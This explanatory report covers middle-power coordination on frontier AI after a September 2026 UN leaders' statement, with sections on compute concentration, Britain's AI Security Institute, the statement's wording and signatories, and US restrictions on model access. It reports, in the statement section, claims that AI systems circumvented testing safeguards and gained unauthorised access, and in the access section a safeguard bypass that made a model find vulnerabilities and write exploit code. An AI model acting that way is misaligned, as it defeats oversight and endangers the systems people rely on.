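# Middle-power coordination on AI after the September 2026 UN statement

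## What is a middle power in AI?

A middle power in AI is a state with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that cannot match either the United States or China on its own. Middle-power coordination is the attempt by such states to win a joint say over the most capable AI systems, nearly all of which American and Chinese companies build. The idea took diplomatic form in September 2026, when the leaders of about twenty countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of the strongest models. How far these states can act together depends a good deal on their starting resources, which differ widely.

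*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. *Compute* is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run these models. An *AI agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it and nobody can recall it. *Pre-deployment testing* checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. For an open-weight model, it is also the last chance to act on the findings.

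### An old term in a new debate

Canadian and Australian diplomats took up the phrase "middle power" in the 1940s to claim more standing in the new United Nations than small states had. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition. Some rank states by the size of their economies, populations and armed forces. Others look at conduct and define a middle power as a state that achieves its aims by building coalitions and working through international bodies, as Canada did in the 1990s when it championed a treaty against landmines. Saudi Arabia easily qualifies by size, while Norway, which has fewer than six million people, qualifies mostly because of its conduct.

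Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, drew new attention to the term "middle power" at the World Economic Forum on 20 January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) argued that the world was living through "a rupture, not a transition", because great powers had turned trade, finance and supply chains into means of coercion. He argued that smaller countries negotiate from weakness when they face a great power alone, and end up competing with each other to be the most accommodating. They could each try to become self-sufficient instead, but he said this would make the world poorer, and that countries could share the cost of protecting themselves. He called on middle powers to form different coalitions for different problems, warning that countries left out of decisions would be harmed by them.

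Carney mentioned AI only twice in the speech, once in a list of investments and once to say that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers". *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by three guest authors for the London defence think tank RUSI, used that phrase to argue for a British-Canadian partnership. In November the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* used it to explain Canadian policy as a whole.

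The term also covers companies alongside governments. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that "the real digital divide" lies between a handful of companies and every government, including the American one. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, goes further and argues that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of AI. If so, a coalition of states would be bargaining with the wrong party. That seems overstated, because the American government can still overrule the companies on its own soil. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its best models, and it later lifted the order. Most other governments don't have this power over the companies.

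### Who holds the compute and the models

Hyperscalers are the companies that run the world's largest fleets of data centres, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in a speech on 28 April 2026 that five companies controlled 70% of global AI compute, up from around 60% a year earlier (Kendall 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). She named no source, but her figures are close to those that Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, had published two weeks before. Epoch estimated that the share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, a period of nearly two years rather than one.

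Epoch's estimate counts chips by who owns them, not who uses them, and weights them by speed. Even the best-known AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the compute behind their models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. As of early 2026 they rented mostly from the same five firms: OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

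The location of compute differs from its ownership, since American companies also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all the leading chips.

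Notable AI models are as concentrated in a few countries as computing hardware is. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. The count uses a list that Epoch selects by hand, so it shows a general pattern rather than a complete tally. The concentration is greater when measured by training compute. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, with data to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the frontier models on Epoch's list.

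Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into a single score. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and always by between four and fourteen months. The gap has since looked narrower on some measures. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The blogger scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July by the Chinese start-up Moonshot, came third on an independent index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills, which worry governments most.

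Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the top American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7% in March 2026. That figure is compatible with a lag measured in months, though it sounds much smaller. The percentage compares scores on one date, while the lag is the time the follower takes to reach the same score, and a gap of a few per cent can take half a year to close.

The evidence for middle powers is thinner and less flattering than it is for China. Mistral, the French company and Europe's best-known developer, released its Medium 3 model in May 2025. It scored about 135 on Epoch's index, level with a model Anthropic had released in October 2024 and below the 139 that China's DeepSeek had reached in January 2025. One model from 2025 proves little about Europe in late 2026, but nothing in the newer figures suggests that a middle power has since reached the frontier.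 The one partial exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London and whose Gemini models Epoch lists under both the United States and Britain, though both the company and the chips it uses are American-owned.

### A loose label

In practice, "middle power" has come to cover almost every country that isn't an AI superpower. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) applies the term to "other major, small and non-great powers", which includes most of the world. These countries have little in common except that they lack superpower status in AI.

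Britain and France each have an economy of more than $3 trillion a year, and Kazakhstan's is roughly a tenth of that. Britain is strong in research, start-ups and chip design (Arm's processor designs are in almost every smartphone), but its industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the developed world. France has Mistral and a large fleet of nuclear power stations. Both have far fewer servers than the leaders. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's compilation, gives Britain 2.7 million installed servers of all kinds, France 1.6 million and Canada 1.2 million, against 33.4 million in the United States and 21.2 million in China. Britain and France differ more in public spending. Stanford HAI found that British public bodies signed AI contracts worth $1.6 billion between 2013 and 2024, while French ones signed contracts worth $320 million.

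Canada did much of the founding research in AI. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal produced several of the advances behind today's language models. American companies then bought the start-ups, hired the researchers and collected most of the commercial return. Canada has energy to spare, but here too foreign investment is outpacing domestic investment. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the C$2 billion the Canadian government has committed to computing power with the C$13 billion Meta has committed to a single data centre in Alberta.

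Norway has produced no well-known frontier model, but it has abundant hydropower and the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* cites a 2025 Epoch estimate that ranks Norway fourth in AI computing power, after the United States, China and the European Union. The ranking does not show how much of that capacity Norwegians control. Kazakhstan is the world's largest producer of uranium and has diplomatic weight in Central Asia, but in AI it is mainly a buyer.

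The Gulf states are the oddest fit. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy on a scale that most European governments lack, and they want a place at the frontier of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed them among a "handful of wealthy dictatorships" on which American AI diplomacy had concentrated while mostly overlooking larger developing countries such as Brazil and Indonesia. Carney addressed his offer on AI to "like-minded democracies", which, taken literally, excludes the Gulf monarchies and Kazakhstan. Calling all these countries middle powers obscures the choice between a broad coalition and one that shares political values.

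### The AI Security Institute

Britain has a rare asset in the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. AISI developed as a research laboratory inside the state, whereas most public bodies that oversee technology are regulators that write rules, read what companies submit and impose penalties. AISI's staff run their own experiments on models built by private, mostly foreign companies, which have given them access by agreement.

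That work needs people whom the civil service rarely attracts. A RUSI paper describes AISI as a "start-up within government" and notes that Britain pays special allowances to recruit specialists from technology companies and universities. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could discover unknown weaknesses in software. Kendall said that AISI tested the model and confirmed the claim, so other governments did not have to take the company's word for it. She was praising her own department's institute, but the episode shows a middle power producing knowledge about a frontier model it could not have built. Several other countries have similar institutes, and Britain chairs their international network.

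### Depend, hedge, build or pool

A middle power can depend on one of the two great powers, hedge between them, build its own systems, or pool resources with other middle powers. Most do some of each. In one speech, for example, Kendall promised public money for British AI companies, called for closer work with middle powers, and reaffirmed Britain's technology deal with the United States.

Countries that depend on another country's AI get the best models soonest. The clearest case is the United Arab Emirates, the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes this as alignment from a position of strength. Few other countries have as much to offer in return, and the June order showed how quickly access can end.

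Hedging has a long history outside AI. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025) described American pressure on countries to choose one power's technology or the other's, and noted that many states had spent decades avoiding such choices. Kazakhstan, which lies between Russia and China, is practised at hedging. Open-weight models help countries hedge because nobody can withdraw a model once a country has downloaded it. But the country still needs chips to run the model, and has to accept that it will be some months behind the best.

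Building alone is the most expensive option for a middle power. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that compute Canada owns is harder for foreigners to restrict. But it will be smaller and probably more expensive than capacity from an American cloud company, and money spent on it can't be spent on using AI. Britain's Sovereign AI programme will invest £500 million in domestic companies. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026 alone. The phrase "sovereign AI" can also mislead, because companies rather than states appear to own most of the projects under that name, which made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

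Carney proposed that middle powers pool their resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match the United States or China individually, but that together they can preserve a meaningful degree of choice. How much pooling helps depends heavily on what they pool. If every country except the United States and China combined all its AI compute, the total would be about 18% of the world's recent supply, and American companies would own part of it. That is a poor basis for building a rival to OpenAI. Shared testing and joint purchasing, which the RUSI paper recommends for Britain and Canada, need far less hardware.

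*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that a middle power's best strategy depends on the speed of AI progress and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. No government yet knows how either will develop. If progress is slow and the gap stays at a few months, a country that never builds a frontier model loses little and does well by adopting AI quickly. If progress is fast and the gap widens, the United States will have both the means and the motive to ration its best systems, and a middle power will need something Washington wants in exchange for access.

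## What does the September 2026 statement ask for, and who signed it?

On 21 September 2026, as heads of government arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly, the leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement. The office of the President of Finland published the text, about a page long, as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is a political declaration, so it binds nobody. Its most ambitious idea is an international institution for AI, but the leaders ask other states only to explore creating one. Several of the first news reports made the statement sound firmer than it is.

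### From a dinner in Lapland to New York

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, put the appeal together in about a week in response to warnings from inside the American AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In early September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade above 10%. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had also warned about where their industry was going.

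Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that if three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published five days before the launch, reported that he was already phoning colleagues abroad about a political response.

The idea of a joint appeal came up at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi, in Finnish Lapland, that was meant to be about the Arctic. Støre and Stubb agreed there to front it. Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026) describes a hectic week of calls to a wide range of countries. Støre spoke to António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, two days before describing the effort to NTB, and flew to Canada on the Sunday to discuss it with Mark Carney.

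That timetable probably explains much of the vagueness in what follows. Twenty governments can approve a page of general language in a week, but they could not have negotiated definitions in that time.

### The risks and the principle

The leaders begin with the benefits of AI and then turn to "serious risks to safety and security". As evidence they say that AI systems have recently circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Their examples all concern the conduct of the systems themselves, and they name no company, model or date. They don't mention biological weapons, fraud, job losses, military use or human extinction, even though Hubinger had warned specifically about extinction. Stubb's office used stronger language in the accompanying press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), which cites Guterres's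 view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks now facing humanity, alongside the climate and inequality crises.

One sentence in the statement closely resembles one the employees wrote in July. Both begin with realising AI's potential, for which the employees wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" and the leaders wrote that "industry, governments and society must act now". Both then move on to addressing risks and strengthening oversight. Nobody involved has confirmed the borrowing, but the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. The leaders' version is more urgent but much less specific, because it replaces the particular action of buying time with a call to act that could mean anything.

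The central principle is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". "Must" is the strongest verb in the document, but the leaders don't make anyone responsible for ensuring this, and they don't define control. It could mean that a person approves each important action, or only that somebody can switch the system off. An AI agent that works alone for hours meets only the second standard, so a company that sells such agents could endorse the principle in good faith.

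The leaders add that states and companies must develop and use AI in line with international law. The law on armed conflict and human rights already applies to AI, so this changes little. The leaders also "welcome" recently launched initiatives on frontier technologies, again without naming any.

### What the leaders ask of companies

The first of the three requests goes to companies. They should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation".

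The strongest word in the statement, "mandatory," is oddly placed in the request to companies. Only a legislature or a regulator can impose a legal duty on a company, yet the leaders' request to governments doesn't mention legislation. On a literal reading, a developer could comply by adopting an internal rule to test every model before release, which the leading developers say they do already. The signatories probably meant more than this. AFP thought so too, and its summary in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes them as urging "binding" safety measures, a word the statement doesn't use.

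The leaders don't say what the tests should look for, what counts as passing, or what should happen when a model fails, such as whether the company should hold it back. When Støre explained the appeal to NTB, he went further than the text he signed, which doesn't mention stopping development. He said that companies need internal controls and inspections, and a way to stop dangerous development and raise the alarm about it.

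"Deployment" is ambiguous too. It can mean the day a company releases a model to the public or the day its own staff start relying on it, which may be months earlier. If the leaders meant public release, their testing requirement would not cover anything a developer does with a model in-house.

The passage on outside evaluation is better drafted because it at least ties access to a purpose. The leaders say companies should give "qualified evaluators" enough access "to assess risks". An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product learns much less than one who can also study a version without its safeguards or read the model's working notes. But the leaders don't say who certifies evaluators, who pays them, or who decides whether access was sufficient when the company and the evaluator disagree. The September statement makes the British AISI's practice of testing by agreement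 an expectation but gives evaluators no right to enforce it.

### What they ask of governments

The statement calls on governments and regional organisations to "further develop and coordinate common standards". Any government could use the word "further" to claim that it has already started. That claim would be fair for the eight EU members on the list, since the EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Kenya or Australia would have to do a good deal of new work to meet the same request.

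The most practical item in the statement is "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". An AI incident is an event in which a system causes serious harm or does something its operators did not allow. The leaders don't say how serious an incident has to be, whether near misses count, or who would receive the reports, and governments would have to negotiate each of these separately. Still, twenty governments could begin sharing reports among themselves without anyone else's permission, provided that companies tell them what happened.

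The leaders also say governments should "ensure" that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. "Ensure" is the strongest verb they address to governments, and this request would also be the most expensive to meet. Few states can test a frontier model, so meeting it would require training people, paying for computing time and persuading companies to give more outsiders access. The leaders offer no money for this. Early in the statement, they also say that tighter oversight must not leave some countries further behind in sharing the benefits of AI. Presumably these two passages made the text easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign, since rules on frontier AI can otherwise look like a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves.

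### An institution to explore

The last request is for all UN members, including the United States and China, to build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". "Explore" is the weakest verb in the document, since a government could satisfy it by commissioning a paper.

The institution would set standards, "enable verification" (help parties check that others are keeping an agreement about AI), and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which further duties or consultations begin, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The leaders don't propose any thresholds or a way of choosing them. Enabling verification is less than carrying it out, convening states means calling a meeting, and nothing in the text would let the institution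 order a company to stop.

Retellings also made this part of the statement sound firmer than it was. The NTB fact box in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) describes an institution that summons states that cross the limits. In the original, states meet to talk when models cross thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) refers to "agreed-upon thresholds", though nobody had agreed on any. In his office's release, Stubb encouraged UN members to act so that such international bodies would exist, rather than just explore the idea.

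Guterres welcomed the initiative. He urged member states to build on existing mechanisms and to coordinate their positions when models pass thresholds that humans have set, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which cites the Emirati news agency WAM. One such mechanism, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a short report on AI safety and the loss of human control at the same time.

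Støre's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. He pointed out that nuclear technology also has two uses, power and bombs, and that states responded with a non-proliferation treaty and an agency with routines and controls. The September statement is still far from that model. IAEA inspectors can enter a facility because governments accepted inspection in legal agreements, and the United States, then the leading nuclear power, proposed the agency in 1953.

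### Who signed

The launch list has 22 names. By region, they represent the following:

| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| EU members | Denmark, Estonia, Finland (president and prime minister), Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain |
| EU institutions | European Commission |
| Rest of Europe | Iceland, Moldova, Norway |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
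| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Singapore |
| North America | Canada |

Most signed through a president or head of government. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

News reports disagree about the number of countries, mostly because of Finland. Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo, both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, so the 22 names come from 20 countries, the figure Finland's president gave on the day. On 22 September the Dutch government also published the text, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) has 21 in its headline but 22 in its web address. Counting every name as a country gives 22, and leaving out the Commission but counting Finland twice gives 21.

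Twenty countries and the Commission signed the statement on launch day. Some later reports give 22 countries plus the Commission. Two more countries could have signed after the launch, because the leaders left the statement open for others to endorse.

The signatories are geographically diverse, but many countries are missing. Only eight of the EU's 27 members signed, and von der Leyen's signature doesn't commit the other nineteen, which include France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. No country from Latin America or South Asia signed. Of the nineteen countries in the G20, the forum of large economies, five signed: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. In January, Carney had offered to work on AI with like-minded democracies, but Bahrain and Kazakhstan also signed the September statement. The text is so general that the signatories didn't have to choose between a broad coalition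 and one that shares political values, but they will have to if they start exchanging sensitive findings about what models can do.

### The middle powers that stayed out

Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil are not on the launch list, and none of the five governments appears to have publicly explained why. Two days later, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* still counted the first four as absent, along with France, whose minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. The outlet rightly warned against reading a missing signature as opposition.

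Britain was not among the signatories, which immediately drew attention at home. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported calls on 22 September for Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to join. In his speech to the General Assembly that day, Burnham set out his own plan, offering Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its coming G20 presidency to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). A few hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same audience that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

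*'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Burnham also used the trip to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States. His government also wants to mediate between Washington and everyone else, so it has an obvious reason not to sign a text that the American president dislikes. This is an inference, since the government hasn't said so. Another possibility is that ministers couldn't agree on even a vague text within a week. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found in October that they were struggling to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover.

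Disagreement with the principle seems the least likely explanation. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations should rally behind the idea that humans must always retain control over AI. The Prime Minister's Office published his remarks as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). By then Britain had also signed a bilateral *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI security and international governance. From the start, NTB had described the Norwegian-Finnish appeal as equivalent to the project Burnham was proposing, in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*.

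France, too, had its own venue, the G7 group of seven large advanced economies, where it held the presidency and was working on ideas for AI. In November France issued its own declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). There is less evidence about Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. They may have had objections or needed more than a week, and some may never have been contacted.

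The missing signatories matter to the statement's content as well as its weight. The leaders want qualified, independent evaluators to examine every frontier model before release, and the best-known public body that does this is British. Governments with AI safety institutes formed an international network in 2024. Five of its ten founding members have signed the September statement: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, on behalf of the EU. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States have not.

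### A coalition or a list of names?

The statement creates no secretariat or working group and sets no budget, deadline or date for a next meeting. The leaders don't promise to report on what they have done. The only provision for the future is a line under the signatures saying that leaders of other countries may still endorse the statement.

When NTB asked Støre who would be responsible for taking the matter forward, he declined to say. He said it might happen within the UN or more regionally, and that time would tell. He also suggested the G7 under French leadership, saying an agreement there would bring in the United States. The idea was sensible, but it would leave the next step to France, which had not signed the statement. Canada and Germany were the only G7 members that had.

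Unlike two earlier declarations, the September statement sets no date for governments to meet again. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference on landmines by inviting governments back to Ottawa the following year to sign a treaty that nobody had yet written. Like the September statement, his invitation had no great power behind it, but it gave governments a date, and 122 states signed in December 1997. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU adopted at Britain's first AI safety summit in November 2023, was as unenforceable as the September statement, but its signatories, including the United States and China, agreed to meet again in 2024.

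The September statement goes further than the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories spoke of developers' "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but did not mention mandatory tests or an institution to verify anything. However, the 2026 signatories were less organised than the Bletchley group. On launch day they had only a list of names and two governments willing to continue the outreach.

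### AI that builds AI

The best-known outside response came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has campaigned since 2014 against large-scale risks from technology. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, welcomed the appeal. He counted the proposed institution and an offer by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to accept on-site inspectors among several "excellent first steps", but he wanted more.

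Brakel's main demand concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round faster. Citing Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, he argued that countries should press companies to limit this practice immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe. He also called for investment in hardware verification, which could let countries check one another's use of AI chips and so support a future deal that includes the United States and China. And he warned governments against passing a law that would shield the companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause. The September statement covers none of these points.

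The gap on self-improvement is serious because the leaders' main safeguard, a test before public release, would come too late. By then, a developer could have had the unreleased model working on its successor for months. The leaders could have narrowed the gap by defining deployment to include use inside the company. They had reason to consider the issue, since they seem to have borrowed phrasing from the employees' letter, which is entirely about automated AI research.

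The two sponsors may not have agreed on whether to slow AI development. Støre said that the most advanced models must be developed at a pace that lets people keep control. In the remarks that Norwegian media carried, Stubb listed competing, cooperating and slowing down as alternatives, and chose cooperating.

Defenders of a broad text have some good arguments. When NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, asked the country's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he more or less conceded that it would change little, but said Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic tool available when a few companies in a few countries lead the research. Støre, asked about Trump's opposition to regulation, said that one can't begin by giving up. Fewer countries would also have signed a demand to restrict research at American companies. The United Arab Emirates, a Stargate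 partner, would have been one of the likeliest to drop out.

There is also a technical defence, which is that nobody has an accepted measure of how much of a company's research AI is doing, or a reliable way for outsiders to check. A limit that no one can verify would mostly restrain honest developers. The employees, who work at the companies concerned, said in July that the world lacks the tools to pace frontier development deliberately.

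This is a fair case against putting Brakel's limit into the statement in September. It doesn't explain why the leaders left out the employees' more modest request for an international effort to develop the tools. That effort would have restricted nobody, and middle powers with strong universities could have started it themselves.

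## What happens when Washington restricts access to a model?

The September statement calls on companies to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks, but the companies don't always get to decide. In June 2026 the American government cut foreigners off from two of the strongest American models, and in September it asked two companies to keep new models from British testers. It reversed both decisions within weeks, but no other government had the power to stop either.

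The harm to other countries depends on the kind of access they lose. Most foreign users are ordinary customers who pay for a model to write code or analyse documents. A few organisations get a powerful model before everyone else, or with fewer safeguards, so they can fix holes in their software before attackers find them. Public bodies such as AISI examine models for safety, to learn what the models can do and how easily someone could get round their safeguards.

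### A short list in April

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos in April 2026, it limited access to selected organisations because a model that finds unknown weaknesses in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders. These organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

*Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access. By June, Glasswing had some international partners, which Anthropic mentioned that month without naming. The European Union was apparently not one of them, since The Decoder reported at the start of July that it was still unclear whether the EU would join. From the launch, most middle powers therefore depended on Anthropic, Washington or the British to learn what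 Mythos could do.

### The June order

On 2 June, Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI security that promised a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government 30 days before a wider release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the order also gave an assurance that this would not become a de facto "licensing regime".

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the directive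 came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the officials' security concern.

The order relied on export controls, which let the Commerce Department restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order could apply to a foreign engineer working in California. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware, according to DW.

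Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The restriction was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could do the same exploit task, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others could check the result. If Anthropic is right, Washington cut its allies off from an ability they could still get from a Chinese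 model.

The suspension ended, and foreign customers regained access to Fable 5, through a bargain between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, prompt warnings about ways around the safeguards, and computing power for government research. Commerce officials cited these commitments as the basis for lifting the controls and reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government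 standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

Ordinary customers lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Some firms had to change their plans. Payne reports in *US weaponises AI IoT Cybersecurity Testing* that many makers of internet-connected devices had meant to use the two models to test their products' security. A similar order against a model that hospitals or tax offices had used for a year would do far more damage. Some organisations might not know they were exposed, because business software can switch to the newest model automatically, as Greenberg Traurig warned.

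The suspension also hurt American customers, which probably helped to keep it short. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which users are foreign nationals, and a developer that can do this could obey a future order without cutting off Americans. Such an order would do much less harm in the United States, so it could last much longer.

### Foreign defenders wait longer

Access for cyber defence returned more slowly outside the United States. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026), all of them American organisations. When the government lifted the controls four days later, it was still negotiating with Anthropic over the company's other partners, domestic and international.

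By then the White House had also sought to restrict OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. This was the first time Washington had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

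In August, CNBC reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, now needed government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only American organisations could use it.

Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, call this a de facto licensing regime, which the June executive order had ruled out. The label fits the models with the strongest hacking abilities but not the whole market, since Fable 5 went back on sale around the world.

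Countries without this access mainly lose time. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British government teams used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which they then fixed. A government without such models will find fewer flaws, and later, while attackers keep looking for them.

Some of the benefit of American access spreads to other countries. If an American company finds a flaw in Windows, Microsoft can send the fix to users everywhere. But nobody in the United States is likely to search a Finnish tax system or a Kenyan health database for flaws. Fixes to shared software also carry a risk, because attackers can study an update to locate the flaw and then target anyone who hasn't installed the update.

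### British testers shut out

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, AISI worked alongside American officials and private testers to try to break the model's safeguards. The June order made no exception for AISI. Coleman and Lawrence conclude that even privileged access for testing depends on politics in Washington.

AISI suffered another setback in September when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, so the problem then seemed limited to one company.

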